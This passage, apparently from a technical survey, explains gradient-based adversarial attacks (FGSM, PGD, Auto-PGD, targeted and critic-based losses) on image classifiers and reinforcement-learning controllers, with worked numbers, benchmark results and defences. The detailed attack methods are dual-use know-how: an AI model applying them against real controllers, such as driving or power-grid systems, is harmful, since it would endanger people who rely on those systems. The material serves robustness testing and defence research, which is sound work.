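| Attack | Start | K | α | αK | Distance an input may need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, photographs, ε = 8 levels | clean | 10 | ε/8 | 1.25ε | ε |
| Nie and colleagues, controllers | clean | 10 | ε/10 | ε | ε |
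| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, during training | random | 7 | ε/4 | 1.75ε | up to 2ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | random | 20 | ε/4 | 5ε | up to 2ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST digits | random | 40 | ε/30 | 1.33ε | up to 2ε |

Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in pixel levels, so that the attack could reach the edge of the box with a manageable amount of computation. At ε = 8 this gives 10 steps, enough to reach the edge even if one step goes in the reverse direction.

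Nie and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, which add up to exactly ε. The input therefore reaches a face only if the sign of the gradient never changes, and in that case the result is identical to FGSM's. One reversed step leaves the input at 0.8ε. In the two-reading example, the attack with this setting ends up alternating between (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4).

In the 7-step attack on CIFAR-10, α is 2 levels and ε is 8, so a pixel can travel 14 of the 16 levels between opposite faces of the box. About one pixel in eight starts too far from a given face to reach it. With 20 steps, every pixel can reach either face. On MNIST, 40 steps allow a total travel of 0.4, which is enough for most pixels if the program clips to the valid range. Nearly every MNIST pixel is black or white and can move in only one direction within that range, so clipping reduces most sides of the box from 0.6 to 0.3.

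Recent tests of image classifiers allow a much larger total step length. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for 20 and 100 steps of ε/10, which total 2ε and 10ε. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing framework, uses 100 steps of 0.007 with a budget of 0.031, for a total of about 23ε.

For controllers, results from Nie and colleagues suggest that testing with a weak attack can greatly overstate robustness. At ε = 5/255, a controller for the Atari game RoadRunner, trained with a method called RADIAL to resist perturbations, scored 23,820 points under the 10-step attack. Under a stronger set of attacks with the same budget, it scored 7,195, less than a third as many. The score of their own controller hardly changed, from 40,905 to 39,924. The stronger set included a 30-step PGD and several versions of FGSM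 with random starts, so the number of steps may not account for the whole difference.

With a large step size α, the attack crosses the box quickly but jumps back and forth over any maximum inside it, as in the oscillation above. At α = 2ε, every input with a non-zero gradient lands on a face of the box at each step, so the attack mostly visits corners. With a small α, the attack settles close to a maximum but needs many steps.

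### Random starts and restarts

A random start also helps when the gradient at the clean observation is zero. In the braking example from the section on FGSM, the gradient is zero below a reading of 0.3, so PGD cannot move from the clean reading of 0.25. With a budget of 0.12, a random start falls between 0.13 and 0.37. It lands above 0.3 with a probability of 0.07/0.24, or 29%, and from there the attack climbs to 0.37. With ten independent starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%.

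In the two-reading example, most but not all random starts work. If both readings cross 1/3 on the same step, both gradients change sign together and the attack oscillates as it did from zero. With α = 0.25, this happens for about 12% of starts drawn uniformly from the box, and two such starts both fail about 1.4% of the time. A tester therefore runs PGD from several random points and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss.

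Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier to withstand PGD. It correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 95.6% of digits perturbed by FGSM.

| Steps per run | Runs | Gradients computed per digit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Going from 40 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and took 60 more gradients, while adding 19 runs of 40 steps lowered it by 2.8 points and took 760 more. A tester with little computing time should therefore lengthen a short run before repeating it, if the start is random.

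### PGD as a "universal" first-order attack

PGD's early reputation came from experiments that Mądry and colleagues ran on image classifiers in 2017. They trained their main CIFAR-10 network on images perturbed by a 7-step PGD attack. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With ε = 8 levels, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by at least ten points.

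An undefended network leaves much less room for such an error. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of a normally trained MNIST classifier from 99.2% to 6.4%. The choice between FGSM and PGD therefore matters most when someone claims that a network is robust.

The group also examined how often PGD gets stuck on a poor maximum. They ran it on five images from each of the two collections, from 100,000 random starts, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were closely bunched, with no extreme outliers, even though the attack had reached many different maxima. Two of these maxima were typically about as far apart as two random points in the box. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between them, as it does in the two-reading example, where it falls from 3 at (1, −1) to 0 at the centre and rises to 3 again at (−1, 1).

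From these results, Mądry's group conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no other attack that relies on gradients of the loss would find significantly higher maxima. If so, a network that withstood PGD would withstand every attack of that kind. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist where gradient methods rarely find them. In their MNIST table, twenty runs succeeded on some digits where one run had failed, so even modest differences in loss between "similar" maxima can decide whether the network's answer changes.

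### AutoAttack and the limits of fixed settings

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that in practice PGD often fell well short of the conjecture. They traced the failures to the fixed step size and the loss function. On the robust networks they examined, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the fixed step size was extremely small. Such small steps did not give better results either, so a large K does not guarantee a strong attack.

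Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts α during the run, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. It begins with α = 2ε, long enough to cross the whole box, and checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves α if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and α did not change at that check. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path while the steps are large.

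An adaptive step size cannot replace the random start. In the two-reading example, Auto-PGD would also stay on the diagonal if it started from zero, because it would move both readings equally at every step.

The second change concerns the loss. Most evaluations of classifiers used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. When that probability is almost 1, the gradient is close to zero, and rounding in the computer can make it exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

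DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant or adding a constant to every score does not change the result. The formula requires at least three outputs, so it does not work for a controller with only two actions.

The choice of loss made more difference than the step size in Croce and Hein's comparison of Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 networks. They ran ordinary PGD at three fixed step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy, the networks' average accuracy was 54.84% under the most effective fixed version (α = ε/4 with momentum) and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. With DLR, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. In the worst case, a network by Pang and colleagues kept an accuracy of 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy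 but 0.00% with a targeted form of DLR.

AutoAttack combines these two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification, and Square Attack searches at random, using the network's outputs but no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. In tests of 49 defended networks, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, so PGD alone can sometimes match AutoAttack if given enough computation.

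The conjecture held up fairly well for the CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry's group. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 44.04%, three points below the reported 47.04%. On their MNIST network, accuracy was 88.56% under Square Attack and 90.57% under either version of Auto-PGD. Square Attack is outside the conjecture because it uses no gradients, but a tester who wants the worst case still needs it. The large failures occurred mostly on other defences, and in many of them another gradient attack with a better loss succeeded, so PGD's weakness was often its loss function rather than its use of gradients.

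AutoAttack has since become the usual benchmark for image classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under attacks with a budget of 8/255. As of April 2026, the top network had an accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the Mądry network. AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on a network's worst-case accuracy, and other attacks have sometimes lowered the figure. The second-ranked network scored higher than the top one under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design lowered this to 73.10%. For another network, extra restarts and a longer random search reduced the accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

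For controllers, Auto-PGD is easier to adopt than the full AutoAttack ensemble, which assumes a choice among classes. Auto-PGD can maximize any attack loss with a usable gradient, including one based on a continuous action. There is also evidence that testing a controller with PGD alone can overstate its robustness. Zhang and colleagues showed that their specially trained Atari controllers resisted PGD at ε = 1/255. Korkmaz changed the actions of such controllers with smaller perturbations, using the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the action.

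Korkmaz describes this as overcoming a certified defence, but a certificate covers only the observations for which a proof exists. In tests by Nie and colleagues, Zhang's method gave such a proof for 60.2% of the actions in RoadRunner, so attacks could still succeed on the rest. In Freeway, which Korkmaz also studied, the proofs covered every action. That result is compatible with Korkmaz's only if the controllers or the observations differed.

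## Attacking controllers that choose among discrete actions

In an attack on an image classifier, the attack loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, but a controller's observations have no such labels. Huang and colleagues instead use the action that the controller ranks highest on the clean observation, assuming that a well-trained controller usually ranks a good action highest. Their attack loss is the cross-entropy with that action treated as the correct class, so raising the loss makes that action less likely.

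### Turning Q-values into probabilities

Controllers trained with A3C, TRPO or PPO already output a probability for each action. A DQN does not, so Huang and colleagues avoid the zero gradient described in the section on FGSM by passing its Q-values through a softmax,

p_i = e^(Q_i/T) / Σ_j e^(Q_j/T)

with the temperature T set to 1. They use these probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the DQN still acts on its largest Q-value.

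Suppose a DQN has three actions with Q = (2.0, 1.5, −1.0). The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 0.37, so the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. If b is the preferred action, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the observation is

∇L = Σ_{i≠b} p_i (∇Q_i − ∇Q_b)

Each term points in the direction that narrows the gap between the preferred action and one alternative, weighted by that alternative's probability. Here the second action has 12 times the weight of the third, so the attack mostly promotes the second action.

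Switching to the second action lowers the controller's estimated return by 0.5, while switching to the third lowers it by 3.0. These losses come from the clean Q-values because the perturbation has not changed the true state. An attack can therefore change the action and still do little harm.

### Four attack losses compared

A tester can use losses other than cross-entropy. The margin loss is the highest Q-value among all other actions minus the Q-value of the action the controller originally preferred, and the action changes when this exceeds zero. A targeted attack raises the log-probability of an action the tester chooses, which can be the one with the lowest Q-value.

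To see how these losses differ, suppose that the Q-values depend on two sensor readings. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to the readings in units of ε, so that each lies between −1 and 1, and let

Q₁ = 2.0, Q₂ = 1.5 + d₁, Q₃ = −1.0 − 2d₁ + 2d₂

The table shows one FGSM step with each loss. The weights are the coefficients of ∇Q₁, ∇Q₂ and ∇Q₃ in the loss gradient at the clean observation.

| Quantity that the attack raises | Weights | Perturbation (d₁, d₂) | Perturbed Q-values | Action taken | Cost in estimated return |
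|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p₁ | (−0.40, 0.37, 0.03) | (1, 1) | (2.0, 2.5, −1.0) | second | 0.5 |
| Margin, Q₂ − Q₁ | (−1, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2.0, 2.5, −3.0) | second | 0.5 |
| Chosen target, log p₂ | (−0.60, 0.63, −0.03) | (1, −1) | (2.0, 2.5, −5.0) | second | 0.5 |
| Lowest Q-value, log p₃ | (−0.60, −0.37, 0.97) | (−1, 1) | (2.0, 0.5, 3.0) | third | 3.0 |

Targeting the action with the lowest Q-value does six times as much damage, but it needs a larger budget. At 60% of the original budget, the first three attacks still raise Q₂ to 2.1 and change the action. The fourth raises Q₃ only to 1.4 and does not change the action, because it needs more than 75% of the original budget. When there are few actions, a tester can run a targeted attack toward each one and keep the successful attack whose target action has the lowest clean Q-value.

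In most networks, a small change to the input may change the scores a lot, so the margin alone is not enough to tell how far the input must move to change the action. Nie and colleagues built controllers whose scores cannot change by more than the largest change to any input value. With a budget of ε, the best score can fall by at most ε and the second-best can rise by at most ε, so a perturbation smaller than half the margin cannot change the action. If the three Q-values above came from such a network, the action would stay the same for any ε below 0.25.

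### When the softmax leaves no gradient

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Anything below half of that, including e^(−104), rounds to zero. If the largest Q-value exceeds all the others by more than about 104, the softmax at T = 1 therefore returns exactly 1 for the preferred action and exactly 0 for the rest. Every weight in the cross-entropy gradient is then zero, and FGSM returns the clean observation. On hardware that treats the very smallest numbers as zero, a gap of about 87 is enough.

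A subtler error begins at a gap of about 17. The preferred action's probability then rounds to 1, so the usual calculation gives its Q-value zero weight in the gradient, while the best rival's keeps a tiny positive weight. Because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, it still moves every input by ε, but now in the direction that raises the rival's Q-value, regardless of the effect on the preferred action's. For example, if raising a reading adds 1 to the rival's Q-value and 2 to the preferred action's, the attack raises that reading and widens the gap.

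The scale of the rewards determines how likely these errors are. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) reduced every Atari reward to −1, 0 or 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each reward count 1% less for every step of delay. The discounted total therefore cannot exceed 100, so a gap of 104 between two actions is unlikely. A controller trained on raw scores in the hundreds or thousands could easily have a gap that large.

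Raising the temperature fixes the problem. With Q = (200, 150, −100), the softmax at T = 1 gives the second action a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², but at T = 100 it returns the original 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The attack weights all rival actions equally when T is very high and promotes only the best rival when T is very low, as the margin loss does. Multiplying every reward by 10 can change the perturbation that FGSM finds at T = 1, even if the controller's decisions stay the same. Reports of a softmax attack should therefore include T and the scale of the Q-values.

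The margin loss does not use the softmax, and its weights stay at −1 and 1 however large the gap is. But it includes only one rival action at a time, and another may be easier to reach. The difference of logits ratio, described in the section on PGD, is a margin loss divided by the spread of the scores.

A targeted cross-entropy attack also keeps its gradient when the controller strongly prefers one action. With a very large gap, the weights are −1 on the preferred action and 1 on the target. The program should compute log p as Q_target/T − log Σ e^(Q_j/T), using a numerically stable routine for the second term. If it computes p first, p may round to zero, making its logarithm minus infinity.

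### Aiming for the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, defined an attack on a controller as a perturbation that makes the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value, more likely. Attacks on image classifiers have no equivalent of a worst action, since any wrong label counts as a success. They criticised Huang and colleagues' loss because lowering the probability of the best action does not necessarily raise that of the worst. In the example above, the cross-entropy attack lowers the probability of the worst action, the third, from 0.030 to 0.018.

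Their attack on a double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate Q-values, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of −log p for the worst action and scale it to an L2 length of 1.
2. Draw several random step lengths and move the observation against the gradient by each of them.
3. For each candidate, find the action that the controller would take.
4. Look up that action's Q-value at the true state, and keep the candidate with the lowest one.

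Steps 3 and 4 check directly for harm, so a candidate that changes the action to a nearly equal one scores poorly, even if it changed the loss a lot.

Pattanaik and colleagues tested this attack on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. It reduced the return more than Huang and colleagues' FGSM. Random sampling with the same check came second, ahead of FGSM and a version of the attack that took as many gradient steps without checking its candidates. This ranking suggests the check contributed at least as much as the new loss, though random sampling also benefits from the small number of sensor readings in these tasks.

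The attack depends on accurate Q-values, and Pattanaik and colleagues assume that training has made them nearly correct. A trained controller seldom takes its worst actions, so it may have little data for estimating their values. In A3C controllers, the critic estimates the value of the state, not of each action, so a tester would have to train a separate Q-network or use the least likely action as a substitute for the worst one.

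### Actions with several parts

Some controllers make several choices at once. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) attacked controllers that direct military units in the strategy game StarCraft II. The network outputs eight scores: two for whether to attack or do nothing, three for the target's horizontal position and three for its vertical position. They treated all eight scores as a single vector, which they found more efficient than the natural approach of finding the preferred option in each group and adding up three cross-entropies. The attack still worked.

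In most cases, FGSM sharply reduced the median reward over 100 episodes at ε = 0.05 or 0.08. Perturbing the 256-by-256-pixel map image caused most of the damage, and perturbing only the 287 other inputs had little effect. The attack failed on one A3C controller, which already earned much less than its PPO counterpart. A PPO controller that the researchers stopped training early, at a similar reward, was also hard to attack.

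To find out why, they measured the loss at 10,000 random points within the budget around one observation. For both weak controllers, the loss was near zero at almost every point, so their action probabilities barely changed. Random sampling cannot rule out a harmful perturbation when the controller has more than 65,000 inputs, for the reasons given in the section on FGSM. Still, a controller that has learned to ignore most of its input is hard to mislead, so its resistance to attack is not evidence that it performs its task well.

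### The first attacks on game-playing controllers

In 2017, Huang and colleagues ran experiments on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five controllers from different random initial weights and kept up to three that came within 80% of the maximum score. In some cases, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one controller met that threshold. Each result is the average score over ten episodes.

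FGSM reduced scores in every game for every algorithm, often by half or more at ε = 0.001. The DQN controllers were the most vulnerable, especially to L-infinity perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Part of the reason may be that a DQN always takes its highest-scoring action, so a perturbation that raises the second action's score just above the first's changes its behaviour every time. In the three-action example, a controller that sampled from the softmax would only increase how often it chose the second action from 37% to about half the time.

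Perturbations that Huang and colleagues computed on one controller also harmed another trained with the same algorithm, though less than a white-box attack did. Transfer between algorithms was weaker still, but in most games it reduced the score significantly, particularly at larger ε. L1 perturbations, however, transferred between algorithms almost without loss for most combinations. Huang and colleagues do not explain this, but an L1 attack can add visible objects, such as the false ball in Pong, which might mislead any controller that tracks the ball.

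According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and colleagues later found that attacks designed for DQN also worked against A2C (a close relative of A3C) and PPO controllers in strategy games. Keeping a controller's weights secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can train a substitute.

Fischer and colleagues measured how much extra damage PGD does. They attacked DQN controllers with ε = 0.004, about one pixel level, using the cross-entropy of the softmax. The table shows undefended controllers' average scores over 15 games.

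| Game | No attack | 1 step | 4 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bank Heist | 222.0 | 17.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −21.0 | −20.7 | −21.0 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 7.4 | −2.8 | 3.8 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One step was enough to ruin all five controllers, and in Pong it produced the lowest possible score. More steps could do more damage to a defended controller. In RoadRunner, the average score of a controller that Fischer and colleagues had trained on perturbed images fell from 11,560 with one step to 9,293 with four and 7,660 with 50. However, chance could explain the decline, because scores varied widely between games, with standard deviations of about 10,000 or more. The attack was also weak for its number of steps, because the step sizes added up to exactly ε, as in the 10-step attack of Nie and colleagues.

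### The RoAd-RL benchmark

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) released a software library for testing controllers and used it to compare attacks and defences on two tasks. In LunarLander, the controller lands a spacecraft using eight readings. In Highway, it drives in traffic using 25 readings of vehicles' positions and motion. They trained discrete-action controllers for both tasks with DQN and PPO, and continuous-action controllers with SAC, another reinforcement-learning algorithm.

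The attacks were FGSM, PGD and JSMA, and JSMA changed only the two readings with the most influence on the output. Mohan and colleagues ran 120 episodes at each of five budgets ε from 0 to 0.05. Their score is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the area for the unattacked controller, so a score of 1 means no loss. Because the area includes small budgets, the score understates the damage at the largest one. If the return fell linearly with ε, a score of 0.793 would correspond to a loss of about 41% at ε = 0.05.

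| Controller, no defence | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the LunarLander DQN, FGSM did more damage than PGD. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one gradient step is enough to reach a region where the action changes. Another possible explanation is their weak PGD setting of ten steps of ε/10, which Fischer and colleagues also used. Step size may not be the whole reason, because a higher attack loss does not guarantee a lower return. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) also found that FGSM reduced a power-grid controller's reward more than PGD did, even though their PGD steps were long enough to cross the box.

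The PPO results do not demonstrate robustness. On LunarLander, the PPO controller was so weak that perturbations sometimes improved its performance, and Mohan and colleagues warn against reading its scores as resistance. The attacks treat the controller's preferred action as correct, an assumption that fails for a controller this weak. On Highway, the PPO controller scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including some that badly damaged other controllers. A controller that took the same action whatever it observed would produce the same scores. The fraction of steps at which the action changed would show whether this one did.

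The defences process each observation after the attack and before the controller receives it. The next table gives their scores for the DQN controllers.

| Defence | Effect on the observation | LunarLander, FGSM | LunarLander, PGD | LunarLander, JSMA | Highway, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 | 0.969 |
| Temporal smoothing | averages the last three observations | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.885 | 0.964 |
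| Median smoothing | takes the median over five observations | 0.794 | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.953 |
| Gaussian noise | adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | 0.728 | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.965 |
| Feature squeezing | rounds each reading to 16 levels | 0.547 | 0.429 | 0.431 | 0.933 |
| Outlier clipping | limits unusually large or small readings | −0.453 | −0.467 | −0.499 | 0.983 |
| Adversarial detection | replaces suspicious observations with an earlier one | −2.018 | −2.019 | −2.027 | 0.979 |

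On LunarLander, the last two defences did far more harm than any attack. Their scores hardly depended on the attack, so the defences themselves must have caused most of the loss. The detector may have mistaken ordinary motion for an attack and left the controller steering by an out-of-date observation. Feature squeezing also did harm, probably because 16 levels are too coarse for landing a spacecraft. A tester should therefore also run every defence without an attack.

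Mohan and colleagues describe temporal smoothing as the most reliable defence on LunarLander, but it raised the DQN's score by only 0.012 under FGSM and lowered it by 0.035 under JSMA. The SAC results support the claim better, since smoothing raised that controller's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. On Highway, however, it cut the SAC controller's score under FGSM from 1.002 to 0.541. The attacks used gradients computed from the controller alone, without the defence. An attacker who knew that the controller averaged three observations could plan for it, so these scores are optimistic for the defences.

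### Defended image controllers and larger changes

Recent defences for controllers that act on images do better than these filters. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest of these defences can withstand PGD and Huang and colleagues' attack even at large budgets. Some defences train the controller to respond smoothly to small changes. Others use a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to reconstruct the true observation before the controller acts on it.

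Sun and colleagues attribute this success partly to the weakness of the attacks. Even at ε = 15/255, a PGD perturbation of a street scene leaves the pedestrians where they were. Their own attack, SHIFT, has no such budget and uses a diffusion model to generate a realistic but false image, for example one without the pedestrians. It steers the generation towards images that make the controller choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state, the same measure of harm that Pattanaik and colleagues used. SHIFT cut the return by more than half in various environments and broke every defence they tested. Those defences may still hold within the budgets they were designed for, since removing a pedestrian changes many pixels by far more than 15 levels.

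## Attacking controllers that output continuous actions

An attack on a discrete controller succeeds when it changes the chosen action. This test is useless for torques or steering angles, because almost any perturbation changes them a little. A tester instead has to measure how far the action moves or estimate how much the change reduces the return.

μ(s) is the action the controller outputs on observation s. If the controller samples its actions from a Gaussian distribution π_s, μ(s) is its mean. The table lists four attack losses, where a\* is an action the tester chooses and Q is a critic.

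| Attack loss | Formula | Gradient at the clean observation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared deviation from the clean action | ‖μ(s′) − μ(s)‖² | always zero |
| KL divergence from the clean action distribution | D_KL(π_s ‖ π_s′) | always zero |
| Closeness to a target action | −‖μ(s′) − a\*‖² | usually non-zero |
| Low critic value | −Q(s, μ(s′)) | usually non-zero |

### Squared deviation and KL divergence

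The squared deviation adds up the squared changes in the controller's outputs. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. For a single action whose mean and standard deviation change from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, it is

D_KL = ln(σ′/σ) + (σ² + (μ′ − μ)²) / (2σ′²) − ½

In the PPO controllers that Zhang and colleagues attacked, the spread does not depend on the observation. Then σ′ = σ, and only (μ′ − μ)²/(2σ²) remains. With several actions and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, the same simplification gives

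D_KL = ½ (μ(s′) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s′) − μ(s))

Zhang and colleagues call the attack that maximises this weighted squared deviation the maximal action difference (MAD) attack. A DDPG controller has no action distribution, so they replace Σ with the identity matrix, and the attack maximises the unweighted squared deviation.

The weights can strongly affect which actions the attack changes. Suppose a controller samples one torque with a standard deviation of 0.5 and another with 0.1. Moving the first torque by 0.3 adds 0.18 to the KL divergence, while moving the second by 0.1 adds 0.50. The attack therefore favours the second torque, even though its standard deviation reflects how much the controller explored during training, not how much that joint affects the robot.

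Some controllers, including most of those trained with SAC, also vary the standard deviation σ with the observation. An attack can then raise the KL divergence without moving the mean. Halving σ gives a divergence of 0.81, the same as moving the mean by 1.27 standard deviations with σ fixed. If the controller always executes the mean action in the test, changing σ has no effect on its actions, so squared deviation is the better loss.

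### Why FGSM returns the clean observation

Let J(s′) be the matrix of derivatives of the controller's outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule, the gradients of the squared deviation and of the fixed-covariance KL divergence are

∇‖μ(s′) − μ(s)‖² = 2 J(s′)ᵀ (μ(s′) − μ(s))

∇D_KL = J(s′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s′) − μ(s))

At s′ = s, μ(s′) − μ(s) is zero, so both gradients are zero for every controller. The gradient of the KL divergence is also zero there when the spread varies with the observation, because the divergence is never negative and equals zero at s. This makes s a minimum, where a smooth function has zero gradient.

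FGSM therefore returns the clean observation, and PGD without a random start stays there however many steps it takes. Using the unsquared distance ‖μ(s′) − μ(s)‖ does not help, because it has a sharp point at s, where the gradient is undefined. Depending on the implementation, the program may return zero or NaN for the gradient.

Rounding can hide the problem. If the program computes the clean action in a separate pass, the two results may differ by about 10⁻⁸ instead of matching exactly. FGSM's sign function turns that difference into a full-sized step, so the attack appears to work even though rounding error determines the step's direction.

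### A random start

For a controller with one reading and one output, μ(s) = tanh(2s), the clean action at s = 0.3 is 0.537. The attack can change the reading by up to ε = 0.1.

| Reading the controller receives | Action | Change in action | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.380 | −0.157 | 0.0247 |
| 0.3 (clean) | 0.537 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.664 | +0.127 | 0.0161 |

The squared deviation has a local maximum at each end of the allowed range, and the one at the lower end is about 53% higher because tanh flattens as its input grows. The gradient is positive above the clean reading of 0.3 and negative below it, so it always points away from that reading. With a step size of 0.05, PGD starting at 0.32 moves to 0.37 and then 0.40, while PGD starting at 0.28 moves to 0.23 and then 0.20. It never crosses 0.3, so the end it reaches depends only on the random start.

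A uniform random start falls on the better side half the time, so with five starts the chance of missing the better end is about 3%. More steps would not help a run that started on the wrong side.

The same thing happens when the controller takes many readings but has a single output. Let g be the gradient of that output and η₀ a small random starting perturbation. The gradient of the squared deviation at the start is approximately 2(g·η₀)g, so its signs match those of g if the random start raised the action and are reversed if it lowered the action. A tester can therefore skip the random start and run FGSM twice, once to raise the output and once to lower it.

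### Langevin noise and a nearby target

Zhang and colleagues escape the zero gradient with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the gradient at every step. For an L-infinity budget, their MAD attack amounts to

s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip( s⁽ᵏ⁾ + α sign(∇D_KL + √(2/(βα)) ξ) )

where α is the step size, ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise and β controls how strong the noise is. On the first step the gradient is zero, so the noise alone chooses the signs and every reading moves by α in a random direction. In effect, the attack begins with a random start of size α and then continues with noisy PGD.

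Zhang and colleagues set β to 10⁻⁵ for training and call it a temperature, but in their formula β is an inverse temperature. With Hopper's ε of 0.075 and a step of ε/10, the formula as printed gives noise with a standard deviation of about 5,200, which would be far larger than almost any gradient. If 10⁻⁵ is the temperature itself, the standard deviation is about 0.05. A tester who uses 10⁻⁵ as β in the printed formula would therefore be running a random attack but reporting it as MAD.

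*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes a different attack, called FGM_C. For each output, it draws a random target within 0.00005 of the clean action, then takes one step that lowers the squared distance to this target. The gradient at the clean observation is tiny but not zero (at most 0.00014 in the tanh example). FGM_C divides the gradient by its L2 length and multiplies it by the chosen perturbation size, so the perturbation has that size however small the gradient is. The step moves the action far past the target, which is used only to set the step's direction.

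With several outputs, the direction is a random mixture of the outputs' gradients. FGM_C therefore avoids changes that the controller ignores, unlike random noise, but it does not search for the mixture that moves the action furthest. The method also needs enough numerical precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 0.537 are about 0.0005 apart, so the target would round to the clean action and the gradient would be zero again.

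### Aiming for a chosen action

With a target further away, the tester chooses which failure to look for, such as full braking, zero torque or a hard left turn. The gradient at the clean observation is −2 J(s)ᵀ(μ(s) − a\*), so FGSM works without a random start unless the controller already outputs a\* or J(s)ᵀ maps the difference μ(s) − a\* to zero.

In the tanh example, a target of −1 makes FGSM lower the reading to 0.2, the end of the allowed range where the action deviates more. If the target is 0.45, FGSM still moves the reading the full distance to 0.2, and the action overshoots to 0.380. PGD with small steps can settle near a reading of 0.242, where the action is 0.45. A tester who wants the largest change should place the target well outside the reachable actions, while one who wants a particular action needs PGD.

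For a robot with few actuators, the tester can target every combination of extreme torques. Hopper has three torques, each between −1 and 1, so there are only eight combinations. The tester can then keep the perturbation that moves the action furthest or, with a good critic, the one that most reduces the critic's estimate of return.

### The critic's value of the perturbed action

A large change in the action is not always harmful. Suppose that in the tanh example the critic's estimate at the true state is Q = 10 − 100(a − 0.6)², so the best action is 0.6. The clean action of 0.537 has a value of 9.60. Raising the action to 0.664 reduces the value by only 0.01, because the new action is about as far from 0.6 as the old one. Lowering it to 0.380 reduces the value by 4.4. An attack that maximizes the squared deviation from the clean action would still score the first change nearly two thirds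 as high as the second.

A critic attack raises −Q(s, μ(s′)) instead, using the gradient

−J(s′)ᵀ ∇_a Q(s, a), evaluated at a = μ(s′)

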